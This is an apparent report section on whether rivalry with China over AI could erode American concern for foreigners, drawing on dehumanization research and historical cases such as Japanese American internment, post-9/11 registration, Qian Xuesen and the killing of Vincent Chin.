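Psychologists used to assume that dehumanization was harder to ask about than dislike, because few people would say outright that a group is less than human. For years they relied on subtle measures instead. In one, people say which emotions a group typically feels. Animals share fear and excitement with humans but not embarrassment or compassion, so researchers count it as mild dehumanization when people attribute fewer uniquely human emotions to foreigners, whether those emotions are pleasant or unpleasant.

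Kteily and colleagues measured dehumanization by asking about it directly. They showed people the "Ascent of Man" drawing, five silhouettes progressing from an ape-like ancestor on all fours to an upright modern human. People then used a slider for each group to show "how evolved" they considered its average member. The researchers converted the slider positions to scores from 0 to 100 and subtracted each group's score from the score the same person gave Americans.

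The researchers showed the drawing to 96 other Americans without any instructions, to check whether the original instructions, which said some people seem "no different than lower animals", had invited insulting answers. The ratings were nearly identical.

The first study used answers from 172 Americans, leaving out respondents of Asian, Hispanic or Middle Eastern background because the list included groups like their own. Americans received an average of 91.5, Japanese people 91.1, Chinese people 88.4 and South Koreans 86.9. Arabs (80.9) and Muslims (77.6) received the lowest averages. The differences from the American average were statistically significant for Chinese people and South Koreans, but not for Japanese people.

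These ratings predate the current rivalry over AI, so they show that some Americans already placed Chinese people below themselves. But at least half of the respondents gave Chinese people the full 100, and a minority pulled the average down. Rivalry cannot explain the whole pattern, because the people of South Korea, an American ally, scored lower than the Chinese. Some respondents may have been thinking of North Korea, or may have known less about Koreans.

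A low score on the scale predicts behavior as well as attitudes. In a later study, Americans who rated Chinese people as less evolved donated less money to a Chinese charity, even after the researchers took account of how much each person disliked Chinese people. This is some of the most direct evidence that dehumanization and concern for foreigners' welfare go together. It is correlational, though, and says nothing about what made those people rate the Chinese low. <br>

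The drawing may also miss the form of dehumanization most relevant to China, the stereotype of Asians as cold and machine-like, which McInerney found in writing about the AI race. Its scale runs from ape to human, so it seems better suited to detecting contempt for people as primitive. Kteily and colleagues cite Australian research in which White Australians rated ethnic Chinese people higher than themselves on traits such as refinement and self-control, but lower on warmth and emotion. They also cite Italian research in which people who saw the Japanese as machine-like were less willing to help Japanese earthquake victims. An American could therefore rate Chinese engineers as fully evolved, with a score of 100, and still care little about what happens to them.

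### After the Boston Marathon bombing

Kteily and colleagues surveyed Americans in pilot studies for the new scale two months before the Boston Marathon bombing of April 15, 2013. Respondents placed Arabs an average of 10.77 points below Americans. The gap was 15.58 points between 11 and 16 days after the bombing, and 10.14 points six months after it.

By the second survey, the public knew that the bombers were the Tsarnaev brothers. They were Muslims of Chechen descent. If the bombing caused the wider gap, respondents held the attack against Arabs even though the attackers were not Arab.

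The researchers surveyed different people each time, so part of the change may reflect who happened to answer. Kellogg Insight's *The Danger of Dehumanizing Others* (2015) notes that the pattern suggests, but can't establish, that the bombing caused the increase. In a separate experiment about a week before the middle survey, some of its respondents had also read a text about threats to American security, while others had read one urging Americans to consider how their own policies affect the world.

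On average, the extra five points came more from higher ratings of Americans than from lower ratings of Arabs. Much of the change may therefore have been national pride, in a week when people were declaring themselves "Boston Strong", and people can feel that pride without thinking worse of anyone else. But the respondents who most strongly suspected Islamic terrorism rated Arabs lower than other respondents did, and Americans no higher. They may have been the people most hostile to Arabs beforehand.

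Here too, the average obscures differences among respondents, at least half of whom rated Arabs no lower than Americans even after the bombing. Subtle dehumanization, such as crediting Arabs with fewer human emotions, was not significantly higher than in the other surveys. Kteily and colleagues suggest that an attack provokes open, conscious dehumanization, which indirect questions may be slow to detect. Some respondents may also have been using the slider to express anger.

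People who dehumanized Arabs were more likely to support drone strikes, torture and attacks on civilians in terrorist strongholds, and less likely to support Arab immigration. They also agreed more with a Twitter post that called for wiping out all Muslims, though very few people agreed with it strongly, and the average answer was 1.52 on a scale from 1 to 7.

*Dehumanization During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Markowitz, Shoots-Reinhard and colleagues, 2021) is harder to reconcile with threat theory. In late March and early April 2020, 917 Americans used a version of the same scale. Between 6.1 and 39 percent dehumanized Asians or Asian Americans, depending on how the researchers counted. People who saw the virus as more dangerous dehumanized less, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, and a second survey a month later gave largely the same result.

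One explanation is that the survey asked about the danger from the virus, not from Chinese people. People who dehumanized were also more likely to believe conspiracy theories about the virus, so they may have felt threatened by the people they thought had made it, not by the disease. If so, a frightening situation has little effect by itself, and much depends on whether people think someone is to blame. That would favor framing AI as a risk, since this framing blames no enemy. But this explanation came after the result was known, and without a matching survey from before the pandemic, nobody can tell how much of the dehumanization was new.

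### Does threat shrink the moral circle?

Ratings of how evolved a group is don't directly measure moral concern. As *Moral expansiveness short form* explains, concern comes in degrees, from recognizing that someone has basic rights to feeling an obligation that overrides everything else. Psychologists at first studied it as all-or-nothing, like the philosopher Peter Singer's moral circle, which has those who count morally inside it and everyone else outside.

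Crimston and colleagues created the Moral Expansiveness Scale to measure those degrees. People place 30 entities, such as a close friend, a dolphin and a coral reef, in one of four zones. According to *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, which used the measure with 341 students, an entity scores 3 points in the inner circle, 2 in the outer circle, 1 in the fringes and 0 outside the moral boundary. The total, at most 90, reflects the breadth and depth of a person's concern.

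*People Who Identify with All of Humanity*, a 2026 article, used a version of the list adapted for China that included foreigners. Answers about a "Chinese citizen" grouped with answers about co-workers and neighbors, while answers about a "foreign citizen" grouped with those about homosexual people and people of other religions. The researchers also found that people who identify with humanity as a whole draw less of a moral distinction between those close to them and those far away. That should encourage anyone who wants to present AI as a danger to all of humanity, though whether a warning about human extinction makes people identify with humanity is a separate question.

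This scale comes closest to measuring the concern that an AI race might narrow, but researchers have learned more from it about who has wide concern than about what changes it. *Awe promotes moral expansiveness via the small-self* makes this point about earlier work, which mostly linked the scale to people's values, their helpfulness or long-standing conditions such as income inequality. Awe seems to widen concern by making people feel small. The terrorism studies don't show whether fear narrows it, because they measured hostility and policy preferences, and someone can favor stricter border checks without caring less about the people those checks stop.

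Even a good experiment with the scale could miss the effect. If an American moved Chinese citizens from the outer circle to outside the boundary, the total would fall by only 2 points out of 90. It might not fall at all if the person, in the same anxious mood, also moved fellow Americans closer in. To test the effect of the AI race, researchers would have to look at the answers about Chinese people separately and compare them with answers about another foreign group, such as Brazilians.

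### When a politician has called the enemy a devil

Threatening language can also have effects after the politicians who used it change their minds. Ghosn and Bayram (2025), in *The cost of dehumanization*, tested this in an experiment with a nationally representative sample of Americans in late 2018. All participants read that the country's top military officer and the head of the CIA believed the United States had to cooperate with Iran to defeat the Islamic State group in Syria. They then read that a fictional senator, John Ramsey, had once opposed working with Iran but now supported it.

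The researchers varied what Ramsey had said earlier. Some participants read only that he had rejected cooperation "under any circumstances". Others read that he had said Iran was run by a "messianic apocalyptic cult" and had compared any agreement with it to a deal with the devil. Half of each group read that Ramsey was a Republican, and the other half read that he was a Democrat. The participants then rated their own support for cooperation from 1 to 4.

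When Ramsey was a Republican, average support was 2.85 after the plain refusal and 2.45 after the cult-and-devil language. The estimated chance that someone strongly supported cooperation fell from 20 to 9 percent. In the study's main regression, the same language had only about a third as much effect when Ramsey was a Democrat. Ghosn and Bayram had expected a difference because they thought voters trust Republicans more to recognize an enemy. Although the language reduced support for working with Iran, about 64 percent of participants across the whole experiment supported it.

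It is doubtful that the experiment tests dehumanization. Ramsey attacked Iran's rulers, not its people, and participants never rated how human they considered Iranians. The harsh version also made Iran sound more aggressive and less trustworthy than the plain one. A person could reasonably hesitate to work with an apocalyptic cult while considering ordinary Iranians fully human. Ghosn and Bayram reply that creating distrust is part of what such language does. That is fair, but it makes the study better evidence about demonizing a government than about dehumanizing a population.

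Demonizing a government may be the more relevant problem for AI. American politicians who demonize China's government may later want an agreement with it on testing dangerous AI systems, and some of their own voters could then resist. That resistance would not necessarily prevent an agreement. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later signed a missile treaty with it.

### A slow threat with no attack

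The strongest evidence of dehumanization comes from the aftermath of bombings and murders, when people had already died and the public soon had someone to blame. The threat from the AI race has so far consisted of warnings about what a foreign government might do in several years. It is uncertain whether people react to such warnings in the same way, more weakly, or hardly at all.

Research on demographic change comes closer to a slow threat, because growing diversity can make majorities feel threatened without any attack. *Integration policies shape ethnic-racial majorities’ threat reactions to increasing diversity* reports three experiments with white Americans and an analysis of surveys of almost 500,000 people in 30 European countries. People reported less threat, or none, when their country had more inclusive policies toward immigrants, even if they had read that their group would become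 a minority. Perhaps people take their government's policies as a sign of how worried to be. If so, barring Chinese researchers could add to the fear that was supposed to justify it. The analogy is loose, though, because these studies were about immigrants, and most Chinese people will never live in the United States.

It is also unclear how long the effect would last. The gap in Boston returned to its earlier level within six months, when the bombing was no longer in the news every day. Warnings about China and AI have continued for nine years. People might stop paying attention to them, or each new warning might renew the effect before it fades. Germann and colleagues found no sign that people get used to terrorist attacks, but even frequent attacks are rare compared with speeches and headlines about a technology race.

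The AI race is also difficult to study because it has no starting date. Kteily and colleagues could compare surveys from before and after the Boston Marathon bombing. Even in an experiment about the AI race, most Americans in the comparison group will already have heard about it. If investigators ever traced a deadly AI-assisted cyberattack to China, researchers could compare attitudes before and after the attack, and the Boston figures would become a much closer guide.

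## When did earlier wars and attacks lead to exclusion and dehumanization?

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941 killed or wounded more than 3,500 Americans. Within a year the US government had forced about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, into guarded camps. People who warn about hostility toward China often begin with this example. New America's *What America's Fear of China Really Says About Us* (2021) lists the Second World War, the Korean War, the Vietnam War and the war on terror as times when fear of a foreign enemy fed racism against Americans who looked like that enemy.

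Fear of an enemy can't by itself explain who was excluded. During World War II, the US government removed Japanese Americans from the West Coast but left nearly all of those in Hawaii in their homes, and it judged most Germans and Italians individually.

### The removal from the West Coast

President Franklin Roosevelt signed *Executive Order 9066*, now in the National Archives, on February 19, 1942. It let military commanders mark out areas "from which any or all persons may be excluded". Roosevelt named no ethnic group in the order, but he and his Cabinet knew that the Army would use it against people of Japanese descent.

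Lieutenant General John DeWitt, who commanded the Army on the West Coast, first urged people of Japanese descent to move inland voluntarily, and about seven percent did. In late March 1942 he began removing the rest on 48 hours' notice, and Congress made disobedience a crime. The Army took families first to racetracks and fairgrounds and then to ten remote camps, where each family had one room in a tar-papered barrack. Nearly 70,000 of the prisoners were citizens, whom the government held without charges or any way to appeal. Most of the others were immigrants whom American law had never allowed to become citizens.

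The first plan required people of Japanese ancestry to leave the coast but did not include camps. Milton Eisenhower, who ran the new civilian agency in charge, wanted most of them to return quickly to a fairly normal life inland. Governors of the mountain states refused, reasoning that anyone dangerous in California would be just as dangerous near the dams and railroads of Wyoming and Idaho. Eisenhower gave in and agreed to confine them, though nobody offered a military reason for doing so. He later called the policy "an inhuman mistake", according to Higgins.

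### Who asked for it

In 1980 Congress created the Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians to find out how the removal had happened. The commission heard more than 750 witnesses and concluded, in the *Summary* of its report, that military necessity did not justify the removal. The chapter *Executive Order 9066* reconstructs in detail the ten weeks between Pearl Harbor and the order.

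Few people demanded a mass removal in the first month. West Coast newspapers were fairly tolerant, and DeWitt himself opposed the idea. "An American citizen, after all, is an American citizen," he said in late December. By then, Navy Secretary Frank Knox had visited Hawaii and told reporters that a "fifth column" of secret enemy supporters had helped the attackers. West Coast papers ran headlines such as "Fifth Column Treachery Told". The government learned soon afterward that the claim was false, but no senior official corrected Knox in public.

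Organized groups took up the story in January. The Joint Immigration Committee and the Native Sons and Daughters of the Golden West had campaigned against Japanese immigrants for decades, and now wrote to newspapers and passed resolutions. At least 38 American Legion posts in Washington State called for the removal of Japanese Americans. Growers' associations, whose members competed with Japanese American farmers, did the same. One growers' official admitted to *The Saturday Evening Post* that his group wanted Japanese Americans gone for selfish reasons.

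Seventeen California counties, including Los Angeles, then passed resolutions, and the state's attorney general, Earl Warren, pressed federal officials to act. On January 30, members of Congress from the Pacific states asked for the evacuation or internment of enemy aliens and of citizens who also held an enemy country's nationality. DeWitt had adopted their position by the next day.

The wider public was less alarmed than its politicians. A government summary of a California poll from about the same time reported that most people thought the authorities had the situation under control, while between 23 and 43 percent wanted further action. In March, after Roosevelt had signed the order, the National Opinion Research Center found that 93 percent of Americans approved of moving Japanese aliens from the coast and 59 percent approved of moving Japanese American citizens. The two surveys asked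 different people different questions, so they can't show whether opinion changed. They do fit securitization theory's point that the audience that matters may be small, in this case the president and a few men in the War Department.

Hardly anyone organized against the evacuation of Japanese Americans. Even most members of the Northern California Civil Liberties Union favored the evacuation orders. More than a thousand people did meet in Los Angeles to plan a defense of Japanese Americans on the evening of February 19, 1942, hours after Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which authorized the evacuation.

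### What the intelligence services knew about loyalty

The commission found that none of the three groups that had investigated the question recommended mass removal. Curtis Munson, a businessman who gathered information for Roosevelt, reported before and after Pearl Harbor that few Japanese Americans on the West Coast were dangerous. Kenneth Ringle of Naval Intelligence estimated that about 3,500 Japanese Americans nationwide, or three percent, might be spies or saboteurs, and said the authorities could identify them individually. Ringle had also learned, by secretly raiding a Japanese consulate, that Japan preferred to hire white Americans as spies. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI director, thought the demand for removal came from political pressure rather than facts.

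Officials disagreed about the loyalty of Japanese Americans. Hoover doubted that those born in the United States would stay loyal if Japan invaded, and the FBI's offices in San Diego and Seattle strongly favored removal. A federal prosecutor in Hawaii testified that even the third generation would side with an invader. Officials had reason to worry, since Japan was winning the war in early 1942. But the Army's General Staff thought a sustained invasion of the West Coast was impossible, and the most cautious investigators still proposed surveillance or case-by-case review.

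DeWitt paid little attention to any of this. He reported that spies were sending radio signals to Japanese submarines, although the Federal Communications Commission had found no active cases. Its staff discovered that the Army and Navy had been reporting each other's broadcasts as Japanese. In his final recommendation, DeWitt treated the absence of sabotage as a sign that people of Japanese descent were waiting to act together, which meant that no evidence could have counted against his suspicion. A year later he told reporters that "a Jap is a Jap".

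By the end of World War II, investigators had documented no espionage or sabotage by Japanese Americans or Japanese residents on the West Coast.

### How the Supreme Court ruled

Fred Korematsu, a U.S.-born citizen, stayed at home in San Leandro, California, when the Army ordered him out. Nobody questioned his loyalty. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944).

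Justice Hugo Black began the majority opinion with an apparently strict rule that legal restrictions on a single racial group are "immediately suspect" and that racial hostility can never justify them. But he then accepted the military's judgment that some Japanese Americans were disloyal and could not be quickly identified. As later confirmation, he cited about 5,000 citizens who had refused to swear unqualified allegiance to the United States. They refused after the government had taken away their homes and liberty, so their answers are poor evidence of how they felt in February 1942.

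Three justices dissented. Frank Murphy quoted DeWitt's official report, which described Japanese Americans as belonging to "an enemy race", and concluded that the removal rested on racism. Robert Jackson worried about the precedent, writing that the principle now "lies about like a loaded weapon", ready for any official with a plausible claim of urgent need. FindLaw's *Korematsu v. United States Case Summary* reproduces Jackson's passage.

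In 2011 Neal Katyal, the government's top Supreme Court lawyer, admitted in *Confession of Error* that his wartime predecessor, Charles Fahy, had misled the Court in cases about the treatment of Japanese Americans. According to ABA Journal's *Acting SG Katyal Tells of Mistakes by a Predecessor*, Fahy never mentioned an intelligence report that found only a small share of Japanese Americans to be a threat. CBS News reported that the missing information could have changed the outcome. That is possible, but the majority was already reluctant to second-guess generals.

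On the day it ruled against Korematsu, the Court also held that the government could not keep detaining citizens it admitted were loyal, more than two years after the camps opened. The Court did not acknowledge that *Korematsu* was wrong until 2018, as POGO's *Acknowledging Judicial Errors* recounts, in a decision that upheld President Trump's limits on entry from several mostly Muslim countries. Katyal, who had argued against those limits, wrote in the subtitle of his 2019 essay *Trump v. Hawaii* that the Court had "simultaneously overturned and revived" *Korematsu*.

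### Why Hawaii was different

Danger did not decide the policy, or Hawaii would have had the largest camps. Japan had attacked Hawaii, where nearly 158,000 people of Japanese ancestry made up more than a third of the population. Yet the authorities took fewer than 2,000 of them into custody during the war, according to the commission's chapter *Hawaii*.

Officials in Washington wanted many more. Knox repeatedly asked for mass removal from Oahu, the main island, and in March 1942 Roosevelt approved a plan to begin with about 20,000 people. General Delos Emmons, who commanded the Army in Hawaii, never openly refused, but he pointed out that ships were scarce and that over 90 percent of the carpenters and nearly all the transportation workers were of Japanese ancestry. He needed them to rebuild the defenses. When asked how many people were dangerous, he estimated 1,550. A year after Pearl Harbor,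 only 59 families had left.

In Hawaii, economic interests favored letting Japanese residents stay. Removing them would have hurt the local economy and the Army, whereas a California grower could gain from a Japanese neighbor's removal. Hawaii also had less of a history of organized anti-Japanese politics, so the demand for removal came from Washington rather than from local lobbies.

Emmons's own judgment also seems to have mattered. When he later took over DeWitt's command, he proposed a smaller prohibited zone and began letting some people return. The war was going better by then, so the change of general was not the only difference.

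Historians have disagreed about how to rank these causes. *America's Two Japanese-American Policies* finds a serious flaw in the usual explanation, which rests on Emmons, labor and shipping, and notes that one early historian mentioned martial law only briefly. The Army governed everyone in Hawaii for most of the war, imposing curfews, censoring the mail and replacing civilian courts with its own. Commanders who could already arrest anyone had less reason to build camps, so restraint toward Japanese Americans came with a severe loss of liberty for the whole population. After the war the Supreme Court ruled that the military courts had been unlawful.

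### Germans and Italians, in two wars

The early plans for the West Coast covered enemy aliens of all three Axis nations, according to the National Park Service's *Manzanar Historic Resource Study/Special History Study*. DeWitt also wanted to move several thousand Germans and Italians, but his superiors would not let him.

The danger from Germany was again no smaller. German submarines sank dozens of ships off the East Coast in early 1942, some in full view of people on the beach, and German agents landed from submarines that year with plans for sabotage. In 1939, the pro-Nazi Bund had drawn more than 20,000 people to a rally in New York. In a government survey of four eastern cities in June 1942, 43 percent of people thought that few or no German aliens were loyal, and 63 percent thought the government was treating them too gently.

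Officials still considered people of German and Italian ancestry individually. The Justice Department held about 11,500 people of German ancestry and 3,000 of Italian ancestry, according to the Densho Encyclopedia's *German and Italian detainees*. The hearings were far from fair, since detainees on the mainland could not bring a lawyer and boards resolved doubts in the government's favor. But release was common, and nobody seriously proposed a mass removal of German American or Italian American citizens.

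The commission's chapter *Germans and German Americans* weighs several explanations for why German Americans were not removed en masse, as Japanese Americans were. More than 1.2 million residents had been born in Germany, and children with two German-born parents brought the total to five million. Removing them would have been enormously expensive, and they voted. A congressional committee dismissed the idea as "out of the question if we intend to win this war". Roosevelt brushed off the Italians as "a lot of opera singers". Japanese immigrants could not vote, and their American-born children were only just reaching voting age. Numbers and prejudice could both explain the difference in treatment, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

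Even the gentler policy sometimes detained people the enemy had persecuted. Under pressure from the State Department, Latin American governments sent more than 4,000 ethnic Germans to the United States, and many of those held were Jewish refugees. Britain had interned 22,000 Germans and Austrians, mostly people with Jewish backgrounds. When officials sort people by nationality, they can easily detain those with the most reason to hate the enemy government.

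German Americans had fared worse in the First World War. After the United States entered it in 1917, the government interned more than 2,000 German aliens and kept others out of Washington, D.C. About half the states restricted teaching in German. A semi-official league of 200,000 volunteer detectives investigated thousands of people and caught no spies, and a mob in Illinois lynched a man. There had been no long campaign against German Americans before the war, so war fever can evidently cause serious mistreatment without old racial hatred. Still, some German American organizations had openly sided with Germany while the United States was neutral, and a few of Germany's supporters had sabotaged arms shipments. Americans therefore had more reason for suspicion than in 1942, but not enough to justify measures such as banning Beethoven's music.

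### How Americans saw the Japanese enemy

Dehumanization was most extreme in the Pacific war. The historian John Dower studied it in *War Without Mercy* (1986), using cartoons, films, songs and official documents from both sides. American cartoonists drew the Japanese as apes, rats and insects. The war correspondent Ernie Pyle wrote that soldiers in Europe saw their enemies as people, while those in the Pacific saw the Japanese as "something subhuman and repulsive". Some troops kept the teeth or skulls of dead Japanese soldiers as souvenirs, and commanders had to forbid the practice.

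Dower also describes the Japanese side, where propagandists drew Americans and Britons as demons and told readers that the Japanese were a uniquely pure people. In both countries, he argues, racial contempt made atrocities easier, and reports of atrocities deepened the contempt. Japanese troops had killed and starved prisoners on a large scale, so it is hard to say how much American hatred came from old racial images and how much from the war. The contrast with Germany suggests the images mattered. Americans commonly spoke of "Nazis", which allowed that some Germans were good, while they used "Japs" for an entire people.

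Polls give some idea of how far this went among civilians. When pollsters asked Americans in December 1944 what the United States should do with Japan as a country after the war, 13 percent said to kill all the Japanese. Another 33 percent wanted to destroy Japan as a political entity, which is much less extreme because it doesn't require killing the people. A *Fortune* survey in December 1945, four months after Japan surrendered, found that almost 23 percent wished the United States had dropped many more atomic bombs before Japan could surrender.

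These minorities were large, given that they supported mass killing. Their views come closest to the lowest level of concern, at which foreign lives hardly count. It is harder to show that such attitudes decided how the United States fought. American bombers burned Tokyo in March 1945, killing around 100,000 people, but Allied bombers had also burned the German cities of Hamburg and Dresden.

The hostility then faded surprisingly quickly. Dower points to the cover of a Marine Corps magazine from September 1945, on which a smiling Marine carries a small, unhappy monkey in a Japanese uniform, now a pet rather than a dangerous ape. American officials soon spoke of the Japanese as pupils whom the occupation would teach democracy, which was kinder but still condescending. A fuller change took longer. When Gallup asked Americans in 1942 to choose words for the Japanese, "treacherous", "cruel" and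 "warlike" were all among the top five, but none of them was by 1966.

Dower argues that the same stereotypes can serve friendship or war, depending on what people need from them. After the war, Japan had lost completely, American soldiers were living there, and the United States soon wanted it as an ally against the Soviet Union and China. The case is therefore weak evidence about how attitudes would recover during a rivalry that neither side wins.

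### An ally under the same prejudice

The war pushed American policy toward Chinese people in the opposite direction. Congress had barred Chinese laborers in 1882, and white Americans had used many of the same "Yellow Peril" images against Chinese and Japanese immigrants. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, China became an American ally. Two weeks after the attack, *Life* magazine printed a guide to telling Chinese and Japanese people apart by their faces. The magazine was trying to keep anti-Japanese prejudice from spreading to Chinese Americans by directing suspicion more precisely at Japanese Americans.

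In December 1943 Congress repealed the exclusion laws and let Chinese immigrants become citizens. Roosevelt had asked it to "correct a historic mistake", but he also said that repeal would silence Japanese propaganda, in which Japan used the laws to tell Asians that America despised them. The new quota was 105 people a year and applied to people of Chinese ancestry wherever they had been born, even a British citizen born in London to Chinese parents. Japanese immigrants did not gain the right to become citizens until 1952.

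Because the quota was so small, the repeal is weak evidence that Americans had come to care more about Chinese people for their own sake. But it shows that a government can quickly loosen an old exclusion when it needs the other country's help. Prejudice against Asians in general cannot explain why Congress helped Chinese people the year after the Army imprisoned people of Japanese descent.

### After September 11, 2001

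The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. The FBI recorded 28 anti-Muslim hate crimes in 2000 and 481 in 2001. The count fell to 155 in 2002 but did not drop below 100 for the rest of the decade. The true numbers were higher, because police departments report to the FBI voluntarily and many victims never go to the police. The anti-Muslim category also leaves out some people whom attackers mistook for Muslims. Four days after the attacks, a man in Arizona shot and killed Balbir Singh Sodhi, a Sikh gas station owner, in what he saw as revenge.

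The U.S. government also detained foreign nationals. In 2003 the Justice Department's inspector general reported on 762 people whom officials had held on immigration charges during the September 11 investigation. The largest group came from Pakistan. The FBI took an average of 80 days to clear each detainee and made little effort to separate real suspects from people its agents had come across by chance.

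A registration program that began in 2002 reached many more people. It required men and boys aged 16 and over from 25 countries, nearly all with Muslim majorities, to report for fingerprinting and interviews if they were in the United States on temporary visas. About 83,000 did so, and officials began deportation proceedings against more than 13,000. The program led to no known terrorism conviction. It excluded people by category, and the government deported some who had come forward to obey the law.

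Zhao (2026), in *The Costs of U.S.-China Militarized Rivalry for Chinese and Asian Americans*, calls the treatment of Muslims, Arabs and others after the September 11 attacks perhaps the most recent and extreme case of discrimination in line with foreign policy. It was much narrower than the internment of Japanese Americans that began in 1942. The government did not intern American Muslims as a group, even though the attackers had killed more people than Japan did at Pearl Harbor. President Bush publicly appealed for restraint, and officials knew what the country now thought of the internment camps. No lobby of competitors stood to gain from removing Muslim families.

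### Was threat alone ever enough?

| Case and outcome | Trigger | Prior prejudice | Organized interests | Evidence of disloyalty | Legal checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese Americans on the West Coast, 1942: mass incarceration | Pearl Harbor and Japanese victories | Strong, with forty years of agitation | Growers, nativist groups and politicians for removal | No documented sabotage or espionage | Failed until December 1944 |
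| Japanese Americans in Hawaii: fewer than 2,000 in custody | The same attack, on Hawaii itself | Weaker | Employers and the Army needed their labor | No sabotage | Suspended under martial law |
| Germans and Italians, 1942: mostly individual detention | War and submarine attacks | Limited | No strong lobby for removal; many voters against | Some, including the Bund and landed saboteurs | Hearings, without lawyers |
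| German Americans, 1917–18: harassment, language bans, some internment | Entry into the war | Little | Volunteer detectives and patriotic societies | Some sabotage before 1917 | Weak |
| Muslims and Arabs after 2001: hate crimes, detention, registration | September 11 | Present | No comparable economic lobby | The attackers were foreign; no sign of disloyalty in the group | Weak for foreign nationals, stronger for citizens |

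Evidence of disloyalty explains little about how the US government treated ethnic groups during World War II. The government treated Japanese Americans more harshly than German Americans, although there were no documented Japanese American saboteurs and some German Americans had joined a Nazi movement. The size of the danger does not explain the treatment any better, since the government ordered the mass removal of Japanese Americans from California but not from Hawaii, which was more exposed to attack.

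The wartime threat mattered on the West Coast because it gave an existing movement an argument that officials found hard to refuse. In peacetime, nativist groups had won bans on Japanese immigration and land ownership, but they had never persuaded Washington to remove people of Japanese descent already living on the coast. In February 1942, an official of the Joint Immigration Committee called the moment "our time to get things done" after a quarter century of trying. DeWitt and the Supreme Court did not stop the removal.

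Lesser harms seem to have required much less. Americans turned on their German neighbors in 1917 without a long history of hating them, and the backlash attacks after September 11 began without anyone organizing them. So a sudden war or mass killing can probably produce hostility by itself, or nearly so, while imprisoning a whole people also took old prejudice, organized pressure and weak resistance. This conclusion rests on five cases, all from one country, that historians remember because something bad happened. Crises that produced no backlash are easier to forget, and counting them would make threat look like an even weaker cause of hostility.

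Officials met much less resistance when they targeted foreigners than when they targeted citizens. In 1942 the Justice Department opposed removing citizens but accepted that the government could intern enemy aliens for their nationality alone. After 2001 the registration program applied only to foreigners. Most of the Chinese students and engineers whom an AI race would affect first are also foreign nationals, so excluding them would take far less fear than the 1942 removal did.

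## Did rivalry short of war narrow concern for foreigners or widen it?

The Cold War and the trade quarrel with Japan in the 1980s resemble the AI race more closely than Pearl Harbor or September 11 does. Both lasted for years without leading to war between the rivals. Americans treated some foreigners worse during these rivalries, but they also did things for other foreigners, and for some of their own citizens, that they had long refused to do.

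### The rocket scientist the United States drove out

Qian Xuesen, a Chinese engineer, arrived at the California Institute of Technology in 1936 and joined a group of students experimenting with rockets. In 1943 he and two others from the group drafted the first document to use the name "Jet Propulsion Laboratory", according to Caltech's *Qian Xuesen (Tsien Hsue-Shen)*. The US government later sent him to Germany to question scientists there, according to the Nuclear Museum. He applied for American citizenship in 1949, the year the Communists took power in China.

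In 1950, weeks before the Korean War began, the government revoked Qian's security clearance. The FBI questioned him about friends from the 1930s who it said had formed a Communist Party cell, and investigators had a 1938 Party document with his name on it. Qian denied any involvement, but he decided to leave because of the suspicion and packed his belongings for China. According to Macmillan's history textbook *The American Promise*, the government then seized the shipment and accused him of taking secret documents.

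The government decided it could not trust Qian, but it would not let him leave the country. He spent five years under surveillance, teaching but shut out of classified research, while Caltech's president flew to Washington to argue his case. In August 1955 the United States lifted the travel ban in exchange for American pilots captured in the Korean War. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had tried to keep Qian, called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Qian went on to lead the Chinese missile program, which built the Dongfeng ballistic missiles and the Long March space rockets.

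Kimball may have overstated the loss. China would probably have built missiles without Qian, since the Soviet Union supplied designs and engineers in the late 1950s. His knowledge of secret American work was also five years old by 1955. But he could train people and organize a program from nothing, which few others in China could do. The United States also lost his future work. At Caltech he had been designing a space plane that later influenced a forerunner of the Space Shuttle.

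It is less clear that Qian lost his clearance for being Chinese. In 1947 President Truman ordered loyalty investigations of everyone entering the executive branch. In 1951 he lowered the standard of proof, which led investigators to reopen the cases of 565 employees they had already cleared. Nearly all of these people were Americans. Frank Malina, a Texan from the same rocket group as Qian, came under investigation too. Qian's nationality mattered more to what followed, because the government could threaten a foreigner with deportation, and papers being shipped to Communist China looked more suspicious than papers being shipped within the United States. The government also gave money to thousands of Chinese students whom the revolution had stranded in America, and let many of them stay.

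The case is therefore a better example of officials giving too little thought to where an excluded expert might go than of officials excluding people by category. That is why critics of the China Initiative, a later Justice Department campaign against Chinese espionage, so often cite it.

### Japanese cars and the killing of Vincent Chin

By 1982 Japanese companies had 22.6 percent of the American car market, and Detroit was laying off workers. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' 1986 report, *Recent Activities Against Citizens and Residents of Asian Descent*, describes bumper stickers in Los Angeles that read "Unemployment Made in Japan". It also describes a car displayed at an automobile exhibit in Flint, Michigan, built as a caricature of a Japanese face, dropping a bomb on Detroit. According to the National Park Service's *Vincent Chin*, politicians and broadcasters called it un-American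 to drive a Japanese car, and some union leaders encouraged members to vandalize the cars and go after their drivers.

On June 19, 1982, Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, was celebrating his upcoming wedding at a club near Detroit when two white men, Ronald Ebens and his stepson Michael Nitz, started an argument with him and used racial insults. A witness heard one of them say "because of you", followed by a complaint about being out of work. After the club threw them out, the two men hunted Chin down, and Ebens beat him with a baseball bat. Chin died four days later. The men apparently thought he was Japanese, so the killing was an extreme case of spillover prejudice against an American whose family came from a different country.

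A Michigan judge gave both men three years' probation and a fine of $3,780 for manslaughter. Asian American groups demanded a federal case, and in 1984 a jury convicted Ebens of violating Chin's civil rights. He was sentenced to 25 years. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 1986 because lawyers for an advocacy group had improperly coached a witness, and a new jury acquitted him. EBSCO's *Vincent Chin murder* notes that neither man spent a day in jail for the killing.

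Of the two attackers, only Nitz had lost his job. Ebens was a foreman at Chrysler. The usual account, including the one in the 1986 report, is that two laid-off autoworkers blamed Japan for their misfortune. Ebens's employment weakens the idea that unemployment led directly to the attack, though it doesn't clear him of racism.

The extent of the hostility is also unclear. The commission looked for national figures on anti-Asian incidents, found none, and would not say whether such incidents had increased. In March 1982, three months before the killing, Roper pollsters asked 2,000 Americans whether each of 15 ethnic groups had been good or bad for the country. The Japanese were rated best of the four Asian groups. Forty-seven percent of respondents said they had been good for the country, and fewer said they had been bad. More respondents rated Koreans and Vietnamese bad than good, although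 South Korea was an ally and most of the Vietnamese were refugees from a Communist government.

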